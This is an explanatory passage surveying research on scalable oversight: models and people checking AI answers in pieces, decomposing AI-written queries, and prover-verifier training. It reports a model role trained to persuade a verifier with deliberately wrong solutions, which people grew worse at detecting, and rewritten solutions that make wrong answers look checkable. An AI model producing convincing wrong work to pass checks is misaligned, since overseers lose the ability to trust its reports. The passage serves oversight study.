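Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran simulations, without human participants, in which a smaller language model questioned a larger one about its answers to exam questions. One such pair worked well on 198 graduate-level science questions, where the smaller model accepted 67% of the right first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenged only those it partly understood.

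These results don't test the theorems, because the smaller model could ask any question and used no evidence threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduced the set-up, warns that the guarantees don't necessarily hold when a language model does the checking.

### People who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) had already tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces, a method it calls factored evaluation. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and colleagues wrote true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. They supported each claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second writer added quotations against them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

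| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row shows the same trade-off as the theorems. The arguments in that row had about four steps each, and requiring every step to hold rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones. The figures also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, accuracy on the longer arguments fell to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims.

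Some steps failed because splitting the argument hid the flaw. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception was political, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing writer couldn't point it out because they could use only quotations.

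Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. A language model split questions into parts and answered them, people supplied answers where the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions, though each figure is based on at most about 30 questions. Accuracy did not improve on questions about whether an AI system was deceiving someone. The researchers think the parts covered what the conversation was about, and nobody judged whether there was deception.

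Splitting a claim works much better when the pieces provably add up to the whole. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, built a program that splits an AI-written database query into smaller queries, each with its own question. The smaller queries recombine into exactly the original, so if their questions fit together properly, a wrong query must contain at least one wrong piece.

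One of their examples is a query for the revenue from orders whose quantity is less than 20% of the average for the same part. A faulty query might compare each order with the average over all parts, which looks plausible in a long block of code. When the query is split into pieces, the mistake is easy to see because the piece that should return a threshold for a given part doesn't take a part as input.

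Twenty students who knew the query language each checked one query whole and another in pieces. They caught 4 of 11 errors in whole queries and 10 of 11 in split ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They rejected no correct queries, but they saw at most nine in each form, too few to show that false alarms are rare. The students checked every piece. Checking only a random sample of pieces would have brought back the problem with the schedule, since one wrong piece can make the whole query wrong.

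### Training a model to write checkable steps

The person's checks also become more reliable if the model writes steps that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family to write such steps, using grade-school arithmetic. A small model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger model learned to play two roles, one rewarded for convincing the small model with right solutions and the other for convincing it with wrong ones. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the small model faced increasingly convincing wrong solutions.

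The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right, and collected 15,983 judgments. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to read, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. Solutions from the two-role training became easier to judge with each round, but by the end they were only about as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training. The method therefore mostly kept solutions from becoming harder to judge as the model got better at arithmetic.

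The results for the other role are a warning, because people became worse at spotting the deliberately wrong solutions as training went on. However, this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The training also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable model solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, while a model trained the older way reached 22.3%.

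A rewritten solution may not describe how the solver reached its answer. Fok and Weld accept this kind of unfaithful explanation if the reader can check it. The rewriting model keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which happens 43% of the time. During training, it lost reward when it made a wrong answer look convincing. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, so we don't know whether readers would notice which ones are wrong.
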